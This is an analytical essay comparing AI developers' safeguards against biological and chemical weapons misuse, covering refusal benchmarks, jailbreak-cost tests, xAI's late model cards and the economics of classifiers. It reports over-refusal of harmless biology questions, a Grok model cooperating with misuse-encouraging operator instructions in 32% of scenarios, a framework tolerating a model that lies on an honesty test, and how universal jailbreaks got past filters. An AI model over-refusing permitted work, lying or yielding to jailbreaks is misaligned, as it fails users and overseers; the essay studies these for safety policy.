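Some of the conflict arises because BioTIER covers only biology, while FAR.AI's totals combine five areas. The expert jailbreaks included ten that were universal in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, whose failures were in the other four areas. Grok 4.5's biology results are therefore consistent with a good BioTIER score. xAI may have worked hard on biology and much less on chemical weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because Grok 4.3, released only a few months earlier, did fail in biology.

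Another possible explanation is that the companies rely on different safeguards. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* examined a later Grok model on BioSecBench-Refusal, the test of whether research agents notice a concealed hazard. Nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about what a task was for, while the other models in the comparison relied overwhelmingly on moderation outside the model.

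A model that reasons carefully about intent should do well on both direct and disguised questions. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reported that agents refused between 1% and 62% of tasks with a concealed hazard. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported that, in a later round of the same test, Grok 4.6 was the strongest model tested at refusing such tasks while still completing routine work. xAI was advertising its own product, but the result fits Grok 4.20's good score on BioTIER.

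The weakness of this approach is that a jailbreak works by misleading the model, and if the model is also the main safeguard, there may be nothing else to catch the answer. In otherwise identical tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, Cisco found that turning on reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by almost 45 percentage points, which suggests that much of that model's protection depends on reasoning. None of this evidence is about Grok 4.5, and xAI may have run classifiers on that model too. But reliance on the model as the main safeguard would explain why Grok can look careful and still be easy to jailbreak.

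GPT-5.5's low scores on direct questions, 67.2% in BioTIER's first round and 52.3% in July, are probably due in part to OpenAI's policy of explaining dual-use biology to the public in general terms. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than recent OpenAI and Google models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. BioTIER counts a substantive answer to a hazardous conceptual question as a failure, whereas FAR.AI's standard is whether a jailbreak gets operational help.

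If that is right, many of GPT-5.5's "failures" on BioTIER are answers that OpenAI means to give. SecureBio saw similar behaviour in its review of unreleased OpenAI models, which regularly steered dual-use questions towards less hazardous answers. It did not test systematically for jailbreaks, and it still worried about how much the models could help an expert with planning. SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about what the public should be able to ask. A refusal rate cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on a prior judgement about which questions a model should refuse.

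The tests diverged in a third way on Gemini 3.1 Pro. By July 2 it refused 73.5% of BioTIER's hazardous questions, up from 45.5% in its first run, evidently because Google had added a filter. Less than two weeks later, FAR.AI repeatedly jailbroke the same model. A filter can raise the refusal rate by blocking plain requests but still let disguised ones through.

### What holds on different tests

GovAI points out that there is no agreed way to judge biological safeguards or compare them across models. Still, some results recur on tests with very different designs, which is a reason not to dismiss all the rankings.

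Anthropic ranked at or near the top in several tests. It led BioTIER, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a very low attack success rate in Cisco's single-message tests. An earlier comparison, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, tested ten commercial models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests in 2025 and found the lowest attack success rate, 2%, for Claude Opus 4. The clearest exception is LatchBio's test of concealed hazards, where xAI reported the best result. The evidence for Anthropic's lead is strongest for its large models, since its smaller ones scored much lower on BioTIER.

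At the other end, the evidence of weak protection at Mistral and DeepSeek is consistent but comes from fewer tests. Mistral Small had the highest attack success rate in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, at 96%, and three other Mistral models had refusal rates of about 10% on BioTIER. DeepSeek's last place agrees with what Cisco, Anthropic and CAISI found in 2025. FAR.AI tested neither company's models in July, so there is no jailbreak cost to compare with Grok's $58. Paying for a jailbreak would gain little, though, if a model already answers 95% of hazardous questions when asked directly.

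Among the developers in the middle, OpenAI's lead over Google in resisting users' attacks seems fairly secure, since both FAR.AI and Gray Swan found it. When users ask dangerous questions directly, which company does better depends on the month. I would not include xAI in a single ranking, because its models were among the best at recognizing dangerous biological requests but among the cheapest to jailbreak for other weapons, and an average would hide both facts.

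Models also differed widely on other sets of questions. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that on a separate biology test only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. The 15% is close to the result on BioTIER, where nine of the 52 models (17%) refused more than 80%. On the monitoring project's second biology test, 40% of models refused more than 80%, so the share of well-protected models does vary with the questions. On both of the project's tests, though, many of the models available at the same time for the same purposes refused fewer than half of the harmful requests.

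## Late and missing safety documents for Grok models

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, both without a system card. It published its first card in August and documented most of its later models. The launch post for Grok 4.7, in September 2026, again linked to no card.

| Model | Released | System card | What xAI reported about biological and chemical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
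| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None found | Nothing |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Filters in place, with no test of how well they work |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | November 17, 2025 | Filter missed 3% of biology and 0% of chemistry requests, or 20% and 12% under attack |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Filter stops "almost all" direct requests, with no figure |
| Grok 4.3 | By May 27, 2026 | Exists, date unclear | Unclear |
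| Grok 4.5 | By July 14, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | Refused 97.9% of dangerous biology and 96.7% of chemistry requests |
| Grok 4.6 | By August 2026 | August 2026 | Refused 100% of both |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | None linked at launch | One outside biosecurity score |

### Two launches without a card

xAI had promised more than this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other leading developers in committing to disclose what its models can do and to be open about its risk assessments, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recounts.

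On February 10, 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework, and a second version ten days later. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover Grok 3, which came out the same month. It listed several public tests of dangerous knowledge but left the thresholds as placeholders. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, xAI wrote "X%" and suggested 15% as an example, when the best models already scored about 35%. The company planned to publish an updated version within three months but took six months.

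Grok 4 came out on July 9. The next day the software developer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that it had no model card (Willison, 2025). xAI did not reply when Nolan asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said publicly that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

xAI published the results six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It called Grok 4's expert-level biology the area of highest concern. On the virology test, the model scored 60% through the programming interface and 71% through the web version, compared with 22% for human experts. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, by 47% to 38%. High scores on such tests don't establish that a model could help someone build a weapon, and xAI judged the overall risk low once its safeguards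 were in place. But customers had already used the model for six weeks without any published account of those safeguards.

The card doesn't show how Grok 4 handled harmful requests during those six weeks. xAI tested the model on thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent, and it answered at most 1% of them, even with jailbreaks. The tests were run with a refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation. xAI wrote that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests with the policy than without it, but gave no figure for the latter. The card also doesn't establish whether the policy was in place on July 9.

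### What the August framework commits xAI to

xAI published the final framework with the card; both bear the date August 20, 2025. xAI (2025) focuses on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its basic commitment is to train and instruct its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit serious crimes.

That would not stop an attacker who hides their intent, so the framework adds a second measure for biology and chemistry. With help from SecureBio, NIST, the research organization RAND and others, xAI identified five critical steps towards a weapon, starting with planning. Filters monitor conversations for these steps and block answers, whatever reason the user gives. xAI relied on refusals alone for cyberattacks, and judged that its models added little to nuclear or radiological risk.

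Under the framework's one numerical threshold for misuse, xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, which xAI also developed with SecureBio. This is arguably an improvement on the draft, whose placeholder thresholds were scores on knowledge tests, because the new threshold measures how often the safeguards fail.

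The limit is still loose, since a model could meet it and still answer four out of 100 restricted questions. xAI didn't specify whether the limit applies when users try jailbreaks. This matters because one universal jailbreak could get answers to most of the other 96. The Grok 4 card, published alongside the framework, did not report the model's score on this benchmark.

xAI weakened some of the framework's wording between the February draft and the final version in August. It wrote in the draft that it would "immediately notify" the police of an imminent catastrophic threat, but in the final version it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. It also removed a promise from the misuse section that outside red teams would test the safeguards. Both versions let xAI exempt vetted users from the restrictions. The only example in the draft was safety auditors, and xAI later added large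 enterprise customers under contract. Both versions also list information that the company "may publish", so launching another model without a model card would not clearly break the framework.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework reduces risk very little. The post mainly criticizes the plans for keeping control of AI, under which xAI accepts a model that lies in up to half the cases on a test of honesty. The author also calls the misuse plans disappointing, but considers them much less important.

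### From Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.7

After August, xAI's cards came out faster. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) followed within a week of the first card. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated September 19, the launch date given in Microsoft's AI model catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025). Both cards reused the refusal test from Grok 4.

In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave the first figures for the filters. They missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and none for restricted chemistry. When xAI added text meant to defeat the filters, they missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests. The model may still refuse requests that the filters miss, so these figures do not prove that Grok 4.1 exceeded the 1-in-20 limit, but they suggest that the result could depend on whether attacks count.

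In the same card, xAI disclosed that it had accidentally run only the English requests in an earlier refusal test it had described as covering six languages. With all six included, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 5% and 7% of harmful requests. Grok 4's reported rate had been zero, on what now looks like an easier test.

xAI's next card, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), repeats the sentence that the input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted biology and chemistry, but omits the miss rates that had supported it. It also repeats the statement that the model does worse than humans on a test of genetic cloning problems. That was true of Grok 4.1, but the card's own table shows Grok 4.20 scoring 67% and humans 60%. xAI most likely copied the statement without updating it, but the error understates the model's ability in the field where xAI had said it was most concerned.

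xAI did let outside evaluators test an early version of Grok 4.20, with a focus on catastrophic risk. It didn't name them or publish what they found. To its credit, it reported some bad news of its own: when an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32% of the company's test scenarios, up from 16% for Grok 4.

Grok 4.3 followed and was available by late May, according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3*. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* refers customers to an xAI model card for safety test results, so a card exists, but the reference doesn't show when xAI published it or what it reports about biology.

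By July 2026 the cards had become much longer and served a different purpose. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has 22 pages, mostly about coding, office work and other abilities, and the company writes that the card's main aim is to show where the model is most useful. It revised the card within a week. The biology section calls Grok 4.5's dangerous knowledge "sub-threshold", without stating the threshold, and concludes that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, somewhat above the 60% reported with xAI's warning about Grok 4, though the two cards may not have used the same questions. The conclusion also doesn't cover beginners, the main focus of OpenAI's "High" threshold.

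The card reports that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of harmful requests under jailbreak attack. In FAR.AI's test that same week, 63 of 1,000 random jailbreaks were universal against it. Both results can be true. Suppose each of the 63 worked on 75% of requests in one of FAR.AI's five areas and failed in the other four, and all the other jailbreaks failed. The average success rate across all jailbreaks and areas would be just under 1%. The card gives only the average, which can be low even for a model that an attacker could break with little effort.

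The cards also became vaguer about where the filters run. In 2025 xAI wrote that it had deployed them "across all product surfaces". The Grok 4.5 card says the model "may be augmented" with them, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* says they run on "some deployment surfaces". Grok 4.6's perfect biology and chemistry scores may therefore not apply everywhere people can use the model. Its card does add a harder test, in which Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most sensitive dual-use biology questions, compared with 83.3% for Grok 4.5.

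SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 on a new, larger base model with what the launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), calls "an entirely new safeguard stack". Older model cards therefore provide little evidence about its protection. The post describes Grok 4.7 as the strongest model the company has tested on refusals and jailbreak resistance. Its only biology figure is 62.4% on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark, and it gives no figure for chemistry.

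xAI also replaced its framework during this period. xAI (2025) issued a successor on December 31 that kept the basic refusal policy, and xAI (2026) revised it on June 30, adopting terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI.

### Google, OpenAI and the July 2025 comparison

xAI's competitors had gaps of their own. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

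Google called its release a preview, but people could already use it. OpenAI had a better excuse because, according to Nolan, the commitments that several companies made at the White House in 2023 covered only models more powerful than the existing state of the art. OpenAI also published a full card for its stronger o3 model the same month. But OpenAI alone decided which of its models counted, which weakens the excuse. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it could hardly have used the same excuse for Grok 4, which it advertised as state of the art.

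In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the dangerous-capability tests that seven developers had each published for one leading model.

| Developer and model | Published biological and chemical tests | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | More than ten, in high detail | 122 pages, 36 on frontier risks |
| OpenAI, o3 | Several, with figures, in moderate detail | About 32 pages, 16 on frontier risks |
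| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, with figures, in moderate detail | 17 pages, 8 on frontier risks |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Mentioned, without results | About 15 pages, 1 on frontier risks |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | 22-page technical report with no safety tests |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai), GLM-4 | None | About 13 pages, 1 on other safety tests |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None | No model card found |

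Anthropic also published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards for its model. Page counts are a crude measure, and the institute recorded only what companies published, so some of the blanks may be tests that a company ran privately. The comparison also came at the worst time for xAI, a few weeks before it published the Grok 4 card. That card included figures and human baselines for biology, which would probably have moved xAI above Meta.

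Published tests of what a model can do are also different from evidence that its safeguards work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another critical post, compares companies' evidence about their safeguards. It says OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that theirs were robust. Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI had not explained what its "filters" were or how well they worked. On this measure, Google was much closer to xAI than the institute's table suggests.

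### Do documents predict protection?

In the summer of 2025, it was reasonable to guess that a company without a system card also had weak safeguards. Some evidence supports this guess for Grok 4. Microsoft warns customers on its *Grok 4* catalogue page that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests than other models in the same range. Microsoft was offering the model to customers, so it had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

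A year later, it would have been wrong to guess from xAI's publication record that Grok had weaker safeguards. In the first round of SecureBio's BioTIER, Grok 4.20 refused more hazardous biology questions than any model from OpenAI or Google, although both companies had better records of publishing safety documents. This may be partly because SecureBio had helped xAI choose which topics its filters block and build its internal benchmark. Such help is a good way to improve a safeguard, but it could lead Grok to refuse a larger share of SecureBio's questions than of similar questions written by others.

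Grok 4.20 is not a perfect counterexample, because xAI was publishing model cards by then and may have improved its documents and its refusals together. Grok 4.5 is a clearer case, because xAI documented it at length and it still took few resources to jailbreak. A company can fix late documentation without fixing weak safeguards, or the reverse.

Publication and BioTIER scores do match at the extremes. Anthropic published the most in July 2025 and led BioTIER in 2026, while DeepSeek published nothing on biological or chemical weapons and had the lowest-scoring model. But with only seven developers, and such different results for those in between, this pattern is too weak a basis for judging a particular model.

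### Who could make xAI publish

The six weeks Grok 4 went without a model card are better evidence about the pressure on xAI. The company launched the model even though it had already missed its own deadline for a safety framework and was not keeping the commitments it had made in Seoul. Researchers at rival companies and journalists complained, and xAI eventually published a card, but nobody whose approval it needed had required one before launch.

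The expense and effort of producing the Grok 4 system card do not convincingly explain its delay. The card has seven pages of text and relies heavily on public benchmarks, and according to Hendrycks, xAI had already run dangerous-capability tests. A small safety staff in a hurry might still have put off writing it up. But hurried companies postpone whatever they can release a product without, and in July 2025 xAI could evidently release Grok 4 without a system card.

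Large resellers may have created some demand for the documents. Microsoft's pages for Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 both refer customers to xAI's model cards, which is useful only if xAI has published them. But the demand had limits, since Microsoft offered Grok 4 despite the model's poor results in Microsoft's own tests.

Once a company publishes a model card, outsiders can check its claims against each other and against their own tests. Readers could see from xAI's own table that the sentence about Grok 4.20's cloning ability was wrong, and they could compare the 0.73% figure for Grok 4.5 with FAR.AI's results. They had no figures to check for Grok 3.

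## The argument that uneven protection shows weak incentives

People who build and test misuse safeguards often conclude from these differences that developers gain little by protecting the public. They reason that if customers, investors or governments rewarded protection by more than it costs, every profit-seeking developer would pay for it. Some developers have not, although they sell similar products to the same kinds of customers. The reward must therefore be small, and the companies with strong safeguards must have other reasons for them.

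The conclusion that incentives are weak is plausible, and much of the testimony from inside the industry supports it. But uneven protection is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because strong incentives could also produce uneven protection.

### Same customers, different safeguards

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison is the strongest evidence for the argument. All four companies it tested sell access to their models through APIs, so a programmer who dislikes one model can switch to another. Yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 but would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

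FAR.AI concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology," because the missing defences are public and already in use at other developers. The gap would show little about incentives if only two companies knew how to build good safeguards.

FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that when his team reports a severe universal jailbreak, one developer replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap", while another treats the same kind of finding as "P0", its highest priority. He called the remaining work "more of an engineering and business problem" than a research problem. Gleave didn't name the developers, and an anecdote can't show how common either reply is. But ignorance of the jailbreak can't explain the first reply, because FAR.AI had just reported it to the developer.

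Anthropic's researchers thank FAR.AI in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for red-teaming versions of their system, so Anthropic had an earlier chance to fix the kinds of weakness FAR.AI looks for. That may have widened the gap among the top developers, but it doesn't excuse Grok. A company with a strong motive to prevent misuse would also invite outsiders to attack its system.

SecureBio puts more of the blame on missing rules. Marshall and colleagues argue that voluntary measures without shared standards or outside accountability have produced a "fragmented, exploitable ecosystem". They hope to improve incentives with a public tracker that shows each model's refusals of hazardous questions alongside its answers to harmless ones.

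This version of the argument doesn't explain why the reward is weak. Buyers may not care about protection against biological weapons, or they may care but be unable to tell who provides it. The second possibility is plausible because, in June 2026, GovAI still found no agreed way to judge these safeguards. Better public scores could help buyers who care tell which developers provide protection, but would do little to make other buyers care.

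The fullest statement of this argument is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that Anthropic's classifiers cut into its margins and that the company uses them because it feels this is right. He says that some rivals run classifiers too, but not all do, and nothing requires a company to keep them. He fears a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each company saves money by dropping its classifiers even though all of them would be better off if everyone kept them. He also calls this a problem of "negative externalities", meaning that the harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller.

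The two diagnoses differ in what they imply about cooperation. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma could escape it by making and enforcing an agreement, because each would gain, but companies whose customers are safe and whose potential victims are strangers have much less reason to agree on anything. Even useful agreements are hard to reach. Gleave described a workshop where someone proposed that developers merely notify one another before training models whose reasoning people cannot read. The proposal met resistance from participants who feared leaking trade secrets.

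Amodei's case for regulation is partly self-interested, because he would benefit from rules that made his competitors bear the same costs. He has less reason to invent his claim about margins. His fear that companies would drop their safeguards had not clearly come true by the summer. Google added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of SecureBio's questions in July than in May, but those results don't suggest that OpenAI was saving money on classifiers.

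The simplest version of the argument doesn't explain why, according to Gleave, both Grok and Gemini held up notably better in biology than against requests about other weapons. If nothing rewarded protection and these companies had no motive of their own, they would have had no reason to protect against biological misuse either. Gleave says that everyone started with biology, partly because the industry's voluntary commitments focused on it, and that dangerous biology is easier to separate from ordinary science than dangerous chemistry is. The companies therefore had some reason to add protections, but it didn't lead them to do much beyond biology.

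### What protection costs

The strength of the argument depends on how much safeguards cost. If they added 25% to a company's computing bill, going without them would show only that the company expected a smaller reward than that for using them. If they add 1%, going without them suggests that the company expects almost no reward, unless the other costs are large.

The computing needed to run classifiers used to be a serious cost. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the 23.7% overhead and extra refusals of their first classifiers "limited the deployment viability" of the system. In his January essay, Amodei put the cost of classifiers at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Anthropic estimates an overhead of about 1% for its newest design on Claude Opus 4 traffic. For every $1 billion a company spends on running its models, those percentages come to $237 million, $50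 million and $10 million.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four successive designs. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
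| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, strong one when needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe first, strong classifier when needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic first used more compute to run a stronger system and then found ways to reduce it. The last design uses less than a twentieth as much compute as the earlier system and was harder to break. The drop in refusals is smaller than in Anthropic's headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05%, because the earlier system in this table had already reached 0.073%.

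The savings may be smaller for small, cheap models. The strong classifier in the final design is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and a classifier of that size increases the cost of running a small model by a larger percentage than it does for a large model.

The cost of engineering is harder to estimate. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours, a little less than one person's working year, attacking Anthropic's final design, and made about 1.7 million attempts across all four designs. The paper on these designs lists 29 authors. Timm and colleagues write that the strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI launched its layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July.

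This is somewhat at odds with FAR.AI's other claim, that a developer can reach its minimum standard just by adopting known defences. A company that adopts a published classifier design still has to train a classifier for its own model and find out where it fails. But Anthropic published its first design in February 2025, 17 months before FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, so Google and xAI had time to follow, and a lack of time excuses them less than it would a small company.

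Some safeguards also put an expensive product at risk. Gleave thinks developers have been slow to filter dangerous material out of training data because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of building a model. He estimates that FAR.AI could test such changes for roughly $100,000 per training run on a small model and $2 million on a much larger one. Those are modest sums for a frontier developer, but a mistake in the main training run would cost far more, so a cautious manager might leave the filter out even if it were nearly free.

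The third drawback is over-refusal. Most models answered more than 98% of BioTIER's 144 harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on hazardous questions, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Anthropic's other strict models answered between 86% and 89%.

Ordinary customers would notice refusals much less often than a reader might expect from those figures. SecureBio wrote many of the harmless questions to be close to the boundary, on subjects such as virology and biosafety, and the refusals cluster there. Most people never ask about such subjects, so Anthropic's classifiers can block only one request in 2,000 in real traffic. (That figure leaves out refusals by the model itself, which BioTIER counts.) The safeguards hinder biologists most, but they occasionally affect amateurs too. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented,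 the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model.

A company can also get substantial protection without refusing many of biologists' harmless questions. In the round in which Grok 4.20 refused about 80% of the hazardous questions, it still answered more than 95% of the harmless ones. After Google added its filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Mistaken refusals increase sharply as the refusal rate for hazardous questions rises from roughly 80% to 95%, but even in that range Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched Sonnet 4.6 on hazardous questions with far fewer mistaken refusals.

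Over-refusal might therefore explain why a company stops at 75% or 80%. It doesn't explain why Mistral's models refused only about 10%.

Biology may be easier to protect than programming, however. Gleave argues that a developer can accept blocking many harmless biology requests but not many harmless programming requests, because malicious code can closely resemble legitimate system software and coding agents bring in much of the revenue. If he is right, developers face the most pressure to keep safeguards narrow where customers spend the most.

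### The chief executives' letter

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who lead rival companies, signed a joint letter calling for laws that, according to Semafor, are meant to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons. The letter could be read as an admission that the market doesn't reward protection and that companies need the law to make them provide it.

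But the law they asked for would regulate another industry. The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), urges legislators to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records. Makers of the machines that produce synthetic DNA and RNA would have duties too. The letter proposes no rules on refusal training, classifiers or safety tests for AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation organized the letter with the Institute for Progress, and that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, also signed it.

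Signing required almost nothing of the AI companies, so their signatures are weak evidence about their own incentives. Companies could also sign without having good safeguards. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed, although the older Meta model in BioTIER refused fewer than 30% of hazardous questions.

The letter is more useful for comparing AI with the DNA synthesis industry, which has relied on voluntary protection for much longer. Several DNA companies formed a consortium in 2009 to develop safeguards, and many of the largest now screen orders even though no law requires it. Yet in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study cited in Amodei's essay, 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of a pandemic virus. Executives from two DNA synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the letter. In this industry, conscientious companies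 pay for screening, others may skip it, and some leading firms ask for a law, which is much like the situation Amodei fears in AI.

Amodei separately called for rules on AI models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June. It proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers, including biological weapons. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices.

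One can read that proposal as an admission that voluntary protection isn't enough, or as an attempt to make competitors pay costs that Anthropic already pays. Either way, Amodei believes that some rivals are avoiding a real expense. That supports the argument, but it doesn't show how much customers would pay for protection.

### How strong incentives could produce the same gap

Inferring weak incentives from uneven protection assumes that developers differ mainly in their motives. They may also differ in how dangerous their models are. A developer with a less capable model has less to protect against and might reasonably spend less on protection, even in a market that rewards it well.

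A small model shows why this matters. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that each company chooses its level of protection, from 0 for none to 1 for the most it can provide, according to this rule:

protection = hazard × (market reward + the company's own motive), capped at 1

Hazard is how much a company's AI model could help an attacker. Market reward is what the company gains commercially from protecting the model, after costs. The company's own motive covers every other reason it has to protect the model, such as its founders' beliefs. Hazard multiplies the other two because even a very conscientious company has little reason to guard a harmless model.

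| Market | Company | Hazard | Market reward | Own motive | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reward | Leading | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weak reward | Middle | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Weak reward | Lagging | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Strong reward | Leading | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Strong reward | Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Strong reward | Lagging | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In the weak-reward market, all three AI models are equally dangerous and the companies differ only in conscience. In the strong-reward market, the companies have the same modest conscience and differ only in how dangerous their models are. Measured protection would be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in one market and 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09 in the other, a difference too small for any real test to detect.

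The rule leaves out a lot. Different customers may reward different things, and a company known for refusing very little could lose sales by adding safeguards, which would make its market reward negative. Real companies probably also differ in both hazard and motive. But adding these details creates more ways to produce the same gap, which makes the inference from the gap to weak incentives less secure.

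### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If the lagging company's AI model becomes as dangerous as the leader's, its protection rises from 0.09 to 0.9 in the strong-reward market. In the weak-reward market, its model was already that dangerous, so its protection stays at 0.1. The most informative comparisons are therefore between companies whose models are equally capable at the same date.

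FAR.AI came fairly close to such a comparison by testing only flagship models, though flagships aren't necessarily equal. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. This is evidence against hazard as the main explanation, but it's not conclusive, because a general benchmark may not measure how much a model would help with a biological weapon.

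Buyers' behaviour is more direct evidence of the market reward. If the reward is strong, some customers should ask for results on weapons safeguards, write requirements into contracts, pay more for a better-protected model or leave a developer after a bad score. Saying they want "safe" AI isn't enough, because a bank may mean that the model shouldn't leak its data, and a developer could satisfy the bank without doing anything about pathogens.

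Sudden pressure offers another test if it has a clear date, such as the day a law takes effect or a tester publishes an embarrassing result. If the pressure adds 0.3 to the market reward, the lagging company's protection rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in the weak-reward market. The same pressure raises it only from 0.09 to 0.12 in the strong-reward market, because the company there still has little to guard against. The leaders' responses are less informative in both markets because their protection was already close to the maximum.

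Safeguards also improve without any new pressure, so explaining an improvement requires knowing when it happened. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in mid-July, about two weeks before launching its public leaderboard, and no longer found the weakness in biology that it had found in Grok 4.3. Someone who compared Grok's biology safeguards in June and August might credit the leaderboard with an improvement xAI had made before the launch.

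## The argument that safeguards follow capability

Developers may have weak safeguards because their models have been weak, not because they are careless. A model that cannot help anyone build a weapon needs little protection, and refusing harmless questions annoys users without making anyone safer. On this view, the developers with the most capable models invest in safeguards first because their models become dangerous first, and the others invest when their own models become dangerous.

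If safeguards follow capability, uneven protection is poor evidence of weak incentives. It would also be less worrying than it looks, because the least protected models would be the least useful to an attacker. Safety frameworks apply the same idea when they tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

The argument fits the leading developers well and the followers much less well. It is also hard to test, because each developer decides when its own model has become dangerous.

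### How the leaders crossed their thresholds

Anthropic is the clearest case of safeguards following capability. Its policy in 2025 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to a May 2025 profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, an ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would not be reliably useful or more detailed than what a search engine would provide. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone make or use such a weapon, particularly someone with basic technical knowledge. Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing an ASL-3 model normally.

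In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help people create bioweapons. Anthropic was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to work through the night and finish testing in 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it after a short delay, which Amodei called "painful".

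Claude Opus 4 followed in May. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported that the model advised novices more effectively than earlier models in the company's internal tests. This time Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help ordinary people, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers. Adler (2025), who used to lead this kind of testing at OpenAI, notes in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that testers at the leading Western companies had cleared all their previous models as too weak for extreme harm.

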